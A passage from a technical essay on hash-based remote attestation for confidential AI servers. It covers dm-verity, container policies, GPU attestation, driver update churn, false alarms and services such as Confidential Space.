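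The other method is a read-only disk checked by a Linux feature called dm-verity. Whoever builds the disk image hashes every block, then hashes those hashes in groups, and so on until a single root hash remains. When the running kernel reads a block, it recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root and returns an error if they do not match. The boot process must also measure the root hash, for instance as one of the kernel's start-up options. Otherwise, an attacker could replace both the disk and the root hash undetected.

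A 4-gigabyte disk has about a million 4-kilobyte blocks, whose SHA-256 hashes take up about 32 megabytes. These hashes stay on the server, and the verifier needs only the 32-byte root hash. Terra's block hashes were hard to interpret, but with dm-verity nobody has to interpret individual hashes, because the verifier accepts or rejects the whole disk.

dm-verity covers every file on the disk, including Python source, whether or not a program ever opens it. IMA gives more detail, because a changed hash in its log identifies a particular file. But IMA only records what happened, whereas dm-verity stops the kernel from using altered data. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* specifies dm-verity, with a hardened kernel and a guest image that NVIDIA builds. This suits a VM that should never change while running, but would not suit the machines Sailer's group tested on, where people installed and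 compiled software as they worked.

### Containers and model weights

Containers are usually downloaded after the VM has started, so their contents are not on the verified disk and the launch measurement cannot include them.

Confidential Containers, an open-source system that runs containers inside confidential VMs, uses a policy that lists the digests of the container images allowed to run. When the host creates the VM, it passes in the policy and puts the policy's hash in the HOST_DATA field (AMD) or MR_CONFIG_ID field (Intel) of the CPU's signed report. Software inside the VM hashes the policy it received, compares the result with that field, and starts only the containers the policy permits. The untrusted host can supply a different policy, but the report will then contain a different hash.

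As Imamura explains, a verifier has to check the whole chain. The launch measurement shows that the expected policy software is running, the field in the report shows which policy that software received, and the policy shows which container images the software can start. If the verifier skips the first check, the VM might contain software that ignores policies.

A container image's digest is the hash of a short file that lists the hashes of the image's contents. One digest can therefore cover the framework, the server program, the Python interpreter and most of the CUDA libraries, which together may be thousands of files. The main exception is CUDA's lowest-level library. It has to be compatible with the kernel driver, so it normally comes from the VM's own image, and the verified disk or IMA has to cover it.

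Settings can also change between deployments while the VM image stays the same. Red Hat (2026) describes "initdata", a package of settings that the VM receives when it is created and that becomes part of its attested state. It can hold certificates, keys or a policy for the container software. Many customers can therefore use the same VM image, with the same approved hash, while each verifier checks its own customer's settings separately.

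The relying party is often a program that controls access to decryption keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a design in which software in the VM collects the CPU and GPU evidence and sends it to a key broker, such as the open-source program Trustee. If the evidence passes, the broker releases the key that decrypts a container image or a model. A machine with the wrong measurements can still start, but it doesn't get the key.

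Spina and colleagues use the same step to protect model weights. They consider it too slow to hash weight files at boot, as IMA would, because the files can exceed 100 gigabytes. (A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would need 50 seconds for 100 gigabytes, which is tolerable for a server that runs for weeks but not for one that has to start on demand.) They propose authenticated encryption instead, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time.

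According to the framework, successfully decrypting a model gives integrity assurance equivalent to hashing it. That is about right for the model's owner but less clear for anyone else, because successful decryption shows only that the file came from someone with the key. The owner could encrypt a different model with the same key, and it would decrypt just as well. A user who wants to know that a particular model is running needs a digest or signature to check. The framework recommends that the software record a digest as evidence and that the model's publisher sign a list of the model's files.

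The framework also covers guardrails, the filters and standing instructions that restrict what a model does. If they are in separate configuration files, IMA can hash each file separately. If they are part of the application's source code, only the container digest covers them, and a verifier cannot tell a changed guardrail from any other edit.

### What remains unmeasured

All of these methods hash files, disk blocks or initial memory, but AI software also produces new code while it runs. PyTorch can compile parts of a model into programs tailored to the GPU, and CUDA can translate a program from an intermediate form into instructions for the particular chip. This code may not exist as files when the VM starts, so the container digest and the disk's root hash may not cover it. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may also miss code that a program generates or fetches at run time.

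How serious this is depends on where the new code comes from. If an approved compiler translates approved source code, the verifier has indirect evidence about the result, as it does for any calculation by approved software. If the program downloads a script and compiles it, the verifier has no such evidence about the code that runs. The measurements alone do not show which happened, so a customer has to either know the approved software well enough to rule out the download or block it with network rules.

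The GPU's attestation report does not identify the process, container or model that was running on the GPU. A user asks whether it could in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. NVIDIA's list of measured components includes the GPU's state during operation, but none of those three. The encrypted channel protects the customer's GPU programs on their way from the VM, but the GPU's report does not include their hashes.

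Spina and colleagues would supplement the hashes with repeated checks on the running system, every 60 seconds by default. The checks look for changes to important kernel structures and compare the programs that start, and the network connections they open, with what the operator expects. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays within the expected behaviour will not set off an alarm. They also have no standard way to watch behaviour on the GPU itself, because GPU vendors do not yet provide the necessary data in a common form.

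A model's behaviour can also change with the data it receives, even when every program is approved. Some systems look up documents while answering a question, and an altered document can alter the answer. The MITRE framework would have operators sign a list of permitted document sources and watch for connections to any others. It treats malicious instructions in a user's prompt as outside attestation's scope.

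## The view that AI software stacks bring the problem back

Frequent patching was a major reason approved-hash lists failed on PCs. NVIDIA's drivers, its CUDA libraries and PyTorch also change many times a year. On one view, the lists will therefore fail on AI servers too, because verifiers will either fall behind the releases and reject healthy machines, or keep so many old approvals that a match means little.

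This view is mostly an inference from the PC record. Poritz and colleagues made the general argument in 2004, before CUDA existed. Lee-Thorp was writing about ordinary operating systems in 2010, and Unmitigated Risk's complaints concern the early boot stages, well below CUDA and PyTorch. NVIDIA comes closest to a direct statement about AI software when it tells operators of confidential AI servers which updates require new reference values. But it treats replacing those values as ordinary maintenance and does not conclude that the method will fail.

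### How often each layer changes

NVIDIA develops its data-centre drivers in numbered branches, such as R580, which receive fixes separately. According to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*, a new feature branch for early adopters appears about every quarter. Production branches appear twice a year and receive fixes for up to a year, while long-term branches receive them for three years.

From December 2025 to early July 2026, NVIDIA published release notes for 13 new Linux versions. The community site endoflife.date, which tracks how long software is supported, lists five more from August to November. That makes 18 versions on eight branches in twelve months, and possibly more, because the site lists only the latest version on each branch.

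By mid-November 2026, three NVIDIA driver branches were within a promised support period: R580, R595 and R620. endoflife.date lists six because it also shows a year of security support for the feature branches R590, R610 and R615. Three is probably the safer number, since NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists August 2026 as the end of life for R610.

Fixes often reach several branches together. On 13 and 14 January 2026, NVIDIA released new versions on R535, R570 and R580, so a verifier with customers on all three had to approve three new versions at once. NVIDIA promises quarterly updates for its long-term branches, but one of them, R580, received at least eight new Linux versions over the twelve months.

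The CUDA toolkit, which contains the CUDA libraries and compilers, changes almost as often. NVIDIA's *Index of /compute/cuda/redist*, a dated directory of releases, lists ten from January to July 2026, and versions 13.4, 13.4 Update 1 and 13.5 came later. Half of those ten were updates to older lines. CUDA 12.8 got a new version in April 2026, more than a year after its previous one, so a verifier can't assume that an old line has stopped changing. Counting toolkit releases also misses some changes, because NVIDIA has issued patches for cuBLAS, its linear-algebra library, separately from the toolkit since March 2026, according to the release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.2*.

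PyTorch (2026) moved from quarterly releases to one every two months. PyTorch's *Release 2.11 Schedule Update* (2026) scheduled version 2.11 for 23 March. Versions 2.12 and 2.13 came next, and PyTorch (2026) scheduled 2.14 for 2 September. Version 2.11 has separate builds for CUDA 13, CUDA 12.8 and computers without a GPU, and each build has its own hashes. NVIDIA also releases a monthly container image that packages PyTorch with NVIDIA's libraries, according to its *PyTorch Release Notes*.

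| Layer | New versions, December 2025 to early December 2026 | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre driver for Linux | At least 18, on eight branches | Some versions since July |
| CUDA toolkit | 13, on eight version lines | Separate cuBLAS patches |
| PyTorch | At least 4 | Several builds of each version |
| NVIDIA's PyTorch container image | About 12 | Customers' own changes to the image |

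That makes at least 47 new versions, or nearly one a week, not counting the guest operating system or an inference server such as vLLM.

A change in one layer can also force a change in another. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5* release notes, each CUDA version from 13.0 to 13.5 has a corresponding driver branch, and new features in 13.5 need a driver from R620 or later. A developer who wants one of those features in a container may therefore need to update the driver in the VM image.

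But no server runs all 47 versions. An operator that stayed on R580, installed every driver update and adopted every monthly container would have had about 20 changes to approve over the year, or one every two and a half weeks, plus any updates to the guest operating system. Each container includes its own CUDA and PyTorch versions, and one digest covers both. Programs built with CUDA 13 run on any driver from R580 onwards, so the operator can usually update the driver without rebuilding the container.

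Twenty approvals a year is tedious but manageable for a competent team. The release counts are a much stronger objection when a verifier must accept machines from many operators, because each may choose different versions and update on different days.

### One driver update from start to finish

NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out what an operator has to do after each kind of change to a confidential AI deployment. In outline, the requirements are:

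| What changes | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Firmware, host kernel, driver, GPU management software, the software that runs confidential containers, or key-release software | Check that NVIDIA still supports the configuration, and update the reference values before releasing production keys |
| Guest image, container policy, attestation software inside the VM, or inference server | Take new measurements, approve the policy change, and keep the values needed for a rollback |
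| Container image, model file or model key | Register the new details, update the key policy, and retire old keys |
| Key broker, verifier or key store | Run tests that should pass and tests that should fail, and check the audit records |

The host kernel is in the first row even though the hardware is supposed to protect the VM from a malicious host. NVIDIA says that updating a component in that row may change the evidence, the support status, or how the GPU's confidential mode behaves. A host kernel update may therefore require a compatibility check without changing any hash that the verifier uses.

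NVIDIA also supplies a form for recording the approved configuration, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. It covers everything from the server's BIOS version to the container's digest, and lists who should provide the evidence for each part. The providers include the server manufacturer, NVIDIA, the platform operator, the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the model's owner.

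Suppose an operator wants to move from driver 580.167.08 to 580.173.02, and its VM image includes the driver on a disk protected by dm-verity. The update goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator looks up the new driver in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. The GPU may need newer firmware first. For one R580 release, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give one minimum VBIOS version for the H100 and H200, another for the H20 and a third for the H800.
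2. The operator builds or downloads a VM image that contains the new driver. The disk's root hash changes, and so do the boot measurements that include it.
3. The operator starts the image on a machine that it trusts, records the measurements and registers them with the service that supplies reference values to the key broker. NVIDIA requires the image's digest to be there before the broker releases any production keys.
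4. For the GPU's own report, the verifier fetches NVIDIA's manifest for the new driver version. The operator doesn't have to enter these hashes.
5. The operator runs the tests in NVIDIA's template. A correct machine has to pass attestation, receive a test key and answer requests. A machine with a modified VM image has to fail, as does one whose GPU is not in confidential-computing mode.
6. The operator moves its servers to the new image in batches. Until it has finished, the key broker has to accept both the old and the new measurements.

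The container and the encrypted model can stay as they are. But if step 1 requires new GPU firmware, the operator has to do a second update, which it may not be able to reverse. NVIDIA does not support downgrading a Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

The procedure supports the view that routine updates create work for whoever maintains the list, but it gives little support to the claim that the work is unmanageable. A driver release changes firmware, kernel modules and libraries, but the operator has to register only a few new values for the image that contains them, and can script most of the steps. If the operator follows NVIDIA's order, in which registration comes before release, servers never have to wait for their hashes to be added to the list.

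### Healthy machines that failed the check

Some GPUs have failed attestation without any sign of an attack, in one case because of a repair. On certain Hopper GPUs with HBM3 memory, NVIDIA's repair mechanism can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses in the chip. This can happen during the diagnostics that precede a return to the manufacturer. The GPU can then stay in service, but the repair changes its hardware measurements.

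NVIDIA lists five driver releases, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, that did not accept the changed measurements. With those drivers, a repaired GPU could produce a mismatch just as a tampered one would. NVIDIA released the first affected version on 23 February 2024 and published the fix, version 550.127.05, on 22 October 2024.

NVIDIA says that these failures are not a security vulnerability and advises customers who see them to refer their security teams to its advisory. The advisory offers an innocent explanation but does not prove that the explanation applies to a particular GPU. To establish that, the security team would need to know that NVIDIA's mechanism had repaired that GPU and that nothing else had changed.

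In another case, the reference values were missing. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer cited a report that the RIM service had no manifest for one version of the H200's VBIOS. The buyer found a manifest for what seemed to be a newer version, but not for the one in the report. A verifier that relies on the service cannot pass a GPU with the unlisted firmware, even if the firmware is genuine.

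The third case is still open. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, lripoll96 (2026) reported that H100 GPUs in confidential VMs on Google Cloud passed attestation after a fresh start but failed after a reboot. The report is issue 132 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public repository for its attestation software. Users had already discussed the mismatch there under issue 90.

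After a VM rebooted on 19 February 2026, record 9 of the GPU's report, labelled "Firmware", did not match the expected hash. The check passed after a fresh start on 1 March, but the VM rebooted automatically the next day and the mismatch returned. Both times, the signatures, certificates, nonce, and driver and VBIOS versions were correct. The unexpected hash was also the same, which led lripoll96 to suspect a repeatable fault rather than random corruption. Further reboots did not fix the mismatch, but stopping the VM completely and starting it again did.

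Google Cloud now lists the index 9 mismatch as a known issue, recommends the same full stop and restart, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA. The notice was still posted in early December 2026, more than nine months after the February failure. lripoll96 had also asked what record 9 measures.

These cases show that a verifier can reject healthy machines for months, even when one company makes the hardware, writes the firmware and publishes the hashes. They are poor evidence that the list had grown too large. With the H200, one entry was missing. With the repaired memory, NVIDIA had not allowed for a legitimate state of its own hardware, and one driver release fixed the problem. The cause of the index 9 mismatch is not public, but the mismatch appeared without any change of driver or VBIOS, so the number of new versions cannot explain it. It looks more like the problem with PCs that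 gave different PCR values on different boots.

Having a single vendor also made a fix possible. When NVIDIA corrected its handling of repaired memory, every customer could get the fix by upgrading. On PCs, no single company could issue fixes for all the other companies' firmware, drivers and programs. But an operator that maintains hashes for its own VM images and containers will probably make similar mistakes, and no outside vendor can correct those.

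### Late updates and stale approvals

A verifier can go wrong by approving a new version too late or by approving an old one for too long. Suppose each driver takes a week to approve, and a group of servers installs every R580 update on the day of release. With eight updates in a year, the verifier would reject those servers for 56 days, or about 15% of the time. If the operator waits for approval before updating, the verifier rejects no servers, but they spend the same 56 days on an older driver. Some of those updates fix security holes, and attackers can study a fix as soon as it is public.

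The delay is easier to control when the same organisation runs the servers and the verifier. A cloud customer may not control when updates happen. Google Cloud, for example, warns that updates to the security processor's firmware on AMD machines can happen at any time. An exact-match rule would reject a VM after such an update. The minimum-version rule that Spina and colleagues recommend for CPU firmware would accept the VM, so this part of the problem is fairly simple to solve.

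Old approvals are dangerous because the host supplies the VM image. An attacker who controls the host can keep a copy of last year's image, start it after a flaw in it becomes public, and exploit that flaw once the VM is running. If the old measurements are still on the list, the signatures will be valid, the hashes will match, and the key broker will release the key before the attack begins.

Under NVIDIA's procedure for a new VM image, operators keep the old measurements in case they need to roll back. They retire old model keys, but the procedure has no step for deleting old measurements. In an emergency, operators can stop releasing keys to a workload, even an approved one, and must record who did so, why, what it affected and how they will approve its return. This protects keys only when someone already suspects the workload, so it doesn't help with an old image that everyone has forgotten.

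Published reference values can remain available long after newer versions of the software come out. An IETF wiki page from April 2025, *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, includes in its example the manifest for driver 535.104.05. That driver dated from August 2023, and by April 2025 NVIDIA had released ten newer versions on the same branch. Keeping the manifest online is reasonable, since it lets a verifier recognise the old driver as genuine. But a verifier that accepts every driver with a valid manifest will accept this one too, even if it has flaws that NVIDIA fixed in the ten later versions.

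A minimum driver version would solve this if later releases always had higher version numbers, but NVIDIA's branches overlap. Version 590.48.01 came out in December 2025 and 580.196.07 in October 2026. A verifier that requires "580.196.07 or higher" would accept the older driver because 590 is higher than 580. The verifier needs a separate minimum for each branch and has to drop a branch when its support ends. With three to six live branches, that leaves a handful of rules to review every few months, far fewer than the hashes in a full list.

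NVIDIA can also withdraw approval of GPU firmware centrally by revoking the certificate behind a manifest. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the verifier's results then include the revocation and the reason for it. For the VM image and the container, the operator or the customer has to remove the old values.

Testing only a few combinations keeps the list short but can leave it out of date. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* lists two tested combinations of server, operating system, firmware and driver. One uses driver 570.172.08, from July 2025. According to endoflife.date, that driver's branch lost support in January 2026, so if a verifier accepted only these two combinations, half its list would now be on an unsupported driver branch.

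### How false alarms weaken real ones

Repeated false alarms make staff more likely to dismiss a real attack. Suppose a company runs 100,000 attestation checks in a year. One check is of a tampered machine, and 100 healthy machines fail because of a bug like the one at index 9. Even if the verifier catches the tampered machine, only one of the 101 mismatches comes from tampering. Staff who have cleared dozens of mismatches with a restart will probably restart the tampered machine too.

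NVIDIA's official advice encourages this habit. It says a measurement mismatch can come from incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software or harmful activity. It then tells the user to reset the device, reload the driver and try again, and to stop using the device and report it only if the failure persists. This is sensible when most failures are harmless, but a restart can erase the evidence of an attack. If a cloud customer stops a VM completely, it may restart on different hardware, so a clean report afterward may come from a different GPU than the one that failed.

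Some of NVIDIA's other instructions have the same weakness. If the nonce in a report does not match, NVIDIA suggests repeating the check with the same driver version or a different one. The mismatch may be a temporary fault, but an attacker replaying an old report would also cause one.

These habits matter less when a program controls the release of a key. As long as the rules stay the same, every retry of a tampered GPU has to pass the full check, and a failed attempt gives the attacker no key. False alarms then mainly cause delays and downtime, though staff may still miss the chance to investigate an attack.

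The larger risk is that an operator tired of restarting VMs relaxes the rules to keep the service running. It might tell its verifier to ignore record 9, but NVIDIA has not explained what that record measures, so the operator would not know which firmware changes it was ignoring. A narrower exception would accept only the unexpected hash that lripoll96 saw both times. The verifier would still reject any other unexpected value, but the operator would have approved a hash without knowing what it represents.

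## The view that AI servers are uniform enough for approved hashes

Poritz and colleagues argued in 2004 that approved-hash lists would not scale, but they made an exception for machines with few, stable configurations. For these, they wrote, binary attestation can be "practical and efficient". Their example was a company network whose managed devices all have, or should have, one of a limited number of configurations. Their other two objections are also much weaker there. The company gives up no privacy when its own machines report to it, and a list that favours particular products does no harm if the company has already chosen those products.

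A data centre that runs AI models arguably fits this exception better than an office network does. PC owners each decide what to install, whereas a data-centre operator can buy thousands of identical servers and start them all from the same image, and nobody then installs games or printer drivers on individual servers. Those servers should all report the same software hashes, so the list grows with the number of releases the operator accepts, not the number of machines. For an operator on one driver branch, that meant about 20 changes a year.

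AI servers also have more uniform hardware than PCs. PC firmware came from many manufacturers, most of which published no reference values. NVIDIA, by contrast, is the main supplier of AI accelerators and publishes signed manifests for its GPUs. For everything above the GPU's firmware, the argument depends on how the operator builds its images.

### One image for the whole stack

In the strictest version of the design, the operator puts the kernel, GPU driver, CUDA libraries, framework and server program into one disk image and makes the disk read-only with dm-verity. One root hash covers every file. Machines install nothing after they start, and the operator has to build a new image, with a new hash, to change even one library.

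Unmitigated Risk, which is pessimistic about PCs and ordinary servers, calls exact matching "the easy case" for anyone who controls the entire image and gets the same measurement every time. Its examples, AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel SGX, usually run software much smaller than an AI stack. But size matters little when one root hash covers the whole disk, as long as nothing on the disk changes after the build.

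One operating-system image can also serve machines with different hardware. Microsoft describes an image that includes support for every kind of confidential-computing hardware and loads only the parts each machine needs.

Continuum, which Edgeless Systems makes for serving AI models, uses this design. Only machines that pass attestation receive the keys to decrypt users' requests. According to version 1.4 of Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation*, anyone with the image can calculate, before a machine boots, the values of the registers that cover the boot loader, kernel, start-up disk and kernel options. PCR 10, Linux's record of individual files, remains unpredictable, but Continuum can manage without it because the read-only disk already covers the files that came with the image.

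### What the verifier stores for Confidential Space

Confidential Space is a Google service that runs one container on data the machine's operator is not supposed to see. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes three parties who need not trust one another: the container's author, the VM's operator, and the data's owner. In an AI deployment, the owner could be a developer with encrypted model weights, and the operator could be a company that serves the model to customers. H100 support became generally available in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*.

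The operating-system image is small and has a read-only root disk. Google has disabled SSH login and the agents that normally install packages or run start-up scripts. Administrators rely on these tools to maintain servers, but a dishonest operator could use them to read the owner's data or change software that had already passed the check.

The owner's key reaches the VM as follows:

1. The VM boots and measures its boot loader, kernel and kernel options into a virtual TPM. The options include the root hash of the read-only disk.
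2. A launcher program on that disk downloads the container and measures it, along with its settings.
3. The VM sends a signed quote and the event log to Google's attestation service. The service replays the log and returns a signed token that describes the machine in readable terms, such as "production image" or "GPU in confidential mode".
4. The owner's access policy compares the token with its conditions. If they match, the VM can use the key.

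Confidential Space therefore departs a little from the single-image design, because the container arrives after the operating system has started. The owner needs very few values, as the conditions in Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* show:

| Part of the machine | What the owner's policy contains | What the owner changes at an update |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system image | The support attribute STABLE | Nothing |
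| Container with the CUDA libraries, framework and server program | Its digest, or the fingerprint of a signing key | Adds the new digest; with a key, nothing |
| The container's start-up command and environment variables | Expected values, or a rule against overriding them | Only values that have changed |
| GPU | Confidential mode "ON"; optionally, driver and VBIOS versions | The version numbers, if the policy includes them |

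The only software hash in this policy is the container's digest. Google keeps the hashes of the operating system and attaches a support attribute to each image. It released one image a month from December 2025 to June 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, an image counts as LATEST for about a month and as STABLE for about six months. A policy that requires STABLE therefore accepts roughly six operating-system versions without listing any of them.

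Requiring LATEST can make a long job fail attestation partway through. The launcher fetches a new token every hour, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, and if Google releases a new image while the job is running, the job's image is no longer LATEST at the next refresh. Google therefore recommends STABLE, but it won't begin removing that attribute from expired images until 1 April 2027. Until then, a policy that requires STABLE may still admit images more than six months old.

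When the container's author releases a new version, the data owner reviews it and adds its digest to the policy. The operator then moves its VMs to the new version, and the owner deletes the old digest. With hourly tokens, the deletion soon stops an old VM from obtaining the key again. Deleting the digest doesn't remove weights that the VM has already decrypted into memory, so if the old version has a serious flaw, the owner also needs the operator to shut down the old VMs.

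NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed Confidential Space on Intel TDX and found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation, but did find configuration weaknesses. An owner can easily make a mistake in the policy. Google also publishes debug images that give the operator full administrator access. These images have no support attribute, so the STABLE condition excludes them. If an owner omits that condition and does not separately exclude debug images, the policy could release the key to a machine whose operator can read everything.

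### The same approach on a cluster

Many operators run containers across a group of servers with Kubernetes, software that decides which server runs which container. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a confidential version. In one configuration, every node (a server in the cluster) is a confidential VM that starts from the same image. A verification service keeps an operator-signed list of the launch measurements and container digests it accepts. Before a container starts, a program on the node checks its digest against the list. Even an attacker who controls Kubernetes can't make a node run a container whose digest isn't on the list.

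To update a container, the operator adds its new digest to the list. To update the node image, the operator adds the new launch measurement, starts new nodes and removes the old measurement. Nodes and containers identify themselves with certificates that last only hours, and each renewal requires another attestation. A machine with a withdrawn measurement therefore drops out of the cluster when its certificate expires. Only an update to the verification service needs a manual check, because every other check depends on that service.

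Asad and colleagues estimate that a team already using Kubernetes would have to add one node image and one allow-list. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, and their estimate is based on the design rather than a measured deployment. Still, it fits the Confidential Space example, where the owner also has very little to maintain.

### What operators give up

On an ordinary server, an administrator can replace a faulty library with one command. With read-only images, the operator has to build a new image, get it approved, and replace every VM that runs the old one.

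Google's *Deploying a Confidential Space Workload with MIGs*, a tutorial on managing groups of these VMs, includes a script that automates the last step. Restarting a VM fetches the current container but keeps the old operating system, so fixing the operating system requires a new VM. The script creates one extra VM, waits until it is healthy, deletes an old one, and repeats this until it has replaced the whole group. Google advises doing this at least monthly.

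One spare VM costs little when the group consists of three small machines, as in the tutorial. For AI servers, the spare needs a GPU, and each new VM has to load the model first. If the weights are 100 gigabytes and load at 1 gigabyte a second, each replacement takes at least 100 seconds, and replacing 100 VMs one at a time would take nearly three hours. An operator with more spare GPUs can replace several VMs at once, but an urgent fix will still take much longer than installing a package.

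The tutorial's health check tests only whether a VM answers on port 22, the SSH port, which works because the tutorial uses debug images. If an operator just switches to another port for production, the check could pass a VM that failed attestation and has no key. The script would then go through the group, replacing each working server with a useless one. A better check would send the model a request and wait for the answer. Registering the new digest before the rollout, as NVIDIA's procedure requires, also prevents this failure.

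Administrators can no longer log in to a production machine to diagnose a fault. They have to reproduce it on a debug image, without the owner's real data. These restrictions seem acceptable for a service that runs the same program on many machines, since the operator needs a way to replace failed servers anyway, but they are harder to justify for a small team with two GPUs and no spare.

### Several clouds, several kinds of firmware

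Confidential Space is simple partly because one company controls almost everything below the container. *Move fast, make shit*, a 2025 blog post by an engineer working on confidential computing at Google, says this kind of vertical integration makes it "much easier to know what reference measurements to use". The engineer adds that a general-purpose attestation service has far more to do, because it has to evaluate images and clouds that belong to others.

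Much of the difficulty comes from virtual firmware, the first software that runs inside a VM. Every major cloud provider supplies its own. AWS publishes its firmware with a reproducible build, although the engineer considers it poorly maintained because it is based on a 2022 version of the open-source code. On Azure, Continuum's users cannot reproduce the firmware measurements. They can compare the stable values with ones they have seen before, and Continuum checks only those by default, because the others change too often to be useful. For this layer, customers have to copy values from a machine they presume is clean, as on PCs.

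Firmware also has to work with the cloud's hypervisor, so a VM may receive a new version the next time it resets. A customer who approved an exact firmware hash could lose access after a reboot without changing any software.

Customers could avoid both problems by supplying their own firmware, whose hash they would already know. Microsoft tried this in a private preview on Azure, but according to the engineer, too few customers wanted to maintain firmware, which is hard to debug without seeing how the hypervisor works. The engineer estimates that proper support would cost a cloud provider at least $20 million to build and at least $1 million a year to maintain. These figures are rough, but they help explain why providers have been slow to offer it.

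A customer can instead leave checking the firmware to an attestation service, but in 2025 the services handled measurements differently. According to the engineer, Google's compared them with the values for Confidential Space, Microsoft's passed them on for the customer to check, and Intel's confirmed that a TDX report was genuine but did not assess the software it described. Since May 2026, Confidential Space has also supported Intel's service as an independent verifier of its software.

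NCC Group concluded that using Intel's service removes the need for implicit trust in Google. That seems too strong for the guest firmware, which Google Cloud's security overview still describes as a trusted part of Google Cloud. An outside verifier can confirm which Google firmware is running, but someone also has to establish that it is harmless.

Clouds differ mostly in the lower layers of the stack. A container has the same digest on Google Cloud, Azure and AWS, so a customer who uses all three can approve one PyTorch container for all of them. But the customer needs a separate way to judge each cloud's firmware, and on some clouds has to trust what the provider says about it.

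### Serving a fixed model

The case for approved hashes is strongest when an operator serves a finished model. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's provider builds and signs the container and encrypts the model. The platform operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software then register reference values for the guest system, the container policy, the container, the GPU's state and the environment. These steps all happen before the machine starts and requests the model's key.

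Users send the service prompts rather than programs, so their requests don't add hashes to the list. The provider also has reason to keep the code fixed, because it has tested that version and wants every server to behave alike. If the weights are in a separate file, the provider may be able to release a new model without changing the container's digest.

Google's current products cover only part of this case. Confidential Space supports one GPU per VM, and according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*, each Kubernetes node must have exactly one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, so it would not fit on that GPU without compression. The one-GPU limit restricts what customers can run on Google's confidential VMs, but it is not a problem with the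 hash list.

### Training and experiments

A long training run can resemble serving, because the operator fixes the code at the start and every machine runs the same container for weeks. The main difficulty is that the operating system underneath may need a security fix before the run ends. Confidential Space VMs have no persistent storage, so the operator would have to save the model's state elsewhere, replace the VMs and resume. If the owner's policy requires LATEST, a new image could interrupt the run within an hour of its release.

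Clusters used for experiments are less uniform. In 2004, Sailer's group limited its claims to machines on which nobody was writing software, but many people write software on a research cluster. If 50 researchers each build four containers a day, they produce 200 new digests a day, or 1,000 in a working week. A script can add them all to the list, but nobody is likely to review that many containers, so the list would only record what the researchers built.

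In C8s's second configuration, each pod (the smallest group of containers that Kubernetes schedules) gets its own confidential VM. The list of permitted containers can be part of that VM's launch measurement, but then every change to the list changes the measurement. Asad and colleagues write that this "scales poorly across many short-lived workloads". For platforms with many customers, they instead put a customer's public key in the measured settings, and the VM accepts any container signed with the matching private key. Attestation then shows that the customer authorised the container, so the verifier doesn't need to approve each digest. By April 2026, only a few workloads used either method, and the group was still working out how to extend signing to a whole platform.

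Confidential Space offers the same choice, and a Google tutorial says that using signatures does not weaken security because the trust boundaries stay the same. That is true in the tutorial's example, where the bank that owns the data also audits each container and controls the signing key. It would not be true if researchers signed their own builds automatically, since anyone who took over a build server could then produce an approved container. As with signed kernels, a policy that checks only the key will keep accepting old versions with known flaws.

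Users of research clusters often share GPUs as well. In C8s, several pods can share a GPU only if they are in the same confidential VM, where the ordinary Linux kernel separates them. A flaw in that kernel could let one user read another's data. Giving each pod its own VM prevents this, but each pod then needs a whole GPU or a fixed partition of one, which may be idle when the researcher isn't running anything.

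*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) checks the application separately from the VM. A module in the VM's kernel hashes the running inference, training or fine-tuning program and signs the result. A separate service compares the hash with the user's policy and releases the keys only if it matches. Researchers can therefore change a training program without rebuilding the VM image, although the user still has to approve its new hash.

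Schambach and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 and measured no slowdown from the extra check compared with an ordinary confidential VM. Confidential computing itself reduced throughput by 62.8% at the smallest batch size and 35.0% at the largest, compared with a normal VM and GPU. The difficulty for experiments is therefore finding someone to judge each new program, not the time hashing takes.

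An operator can avoid that by approving a standard environment once and letting researchers run any code inside it. In a notebook, for example, a researcher types code into a running Python interpreter, so there is no finished program to hash beforehand. The approved hash then shows that the researcher started with a genuine copy of PyTorch, but not what they did with it. That may be enough for a company that trusts its own researchers and only wants to keep its data from the cloud provider. A hospital that shares patient records with those researchers also needs to know that their code will not copy the records elsewhere, which the hash of the standard environment cannot show.

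## The view that a hash says too little about what software does

The hospital would have the same difficulty if its list held only one hash, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. On this view, lists grow long because verifiers can't check behaviour and use hashes instead, so every edit needs a new entry, whether it is harmless or dangerous.

Several researchers argued in 2004 that a hash reveals too little about what software does. Sadeghi and Stüble wrote in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that in nearly all practical cases the verifier wants to know whether a machine has certain properties, not what its exact configuration is. By properties they meant aspects of the machine's behaviour that bear on some requirement. For example, a machine might keep its processes strictly separate or have built-in measures that satisfy privacy law. Two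 machines with different software could share either property, and most patches would leave it intact.

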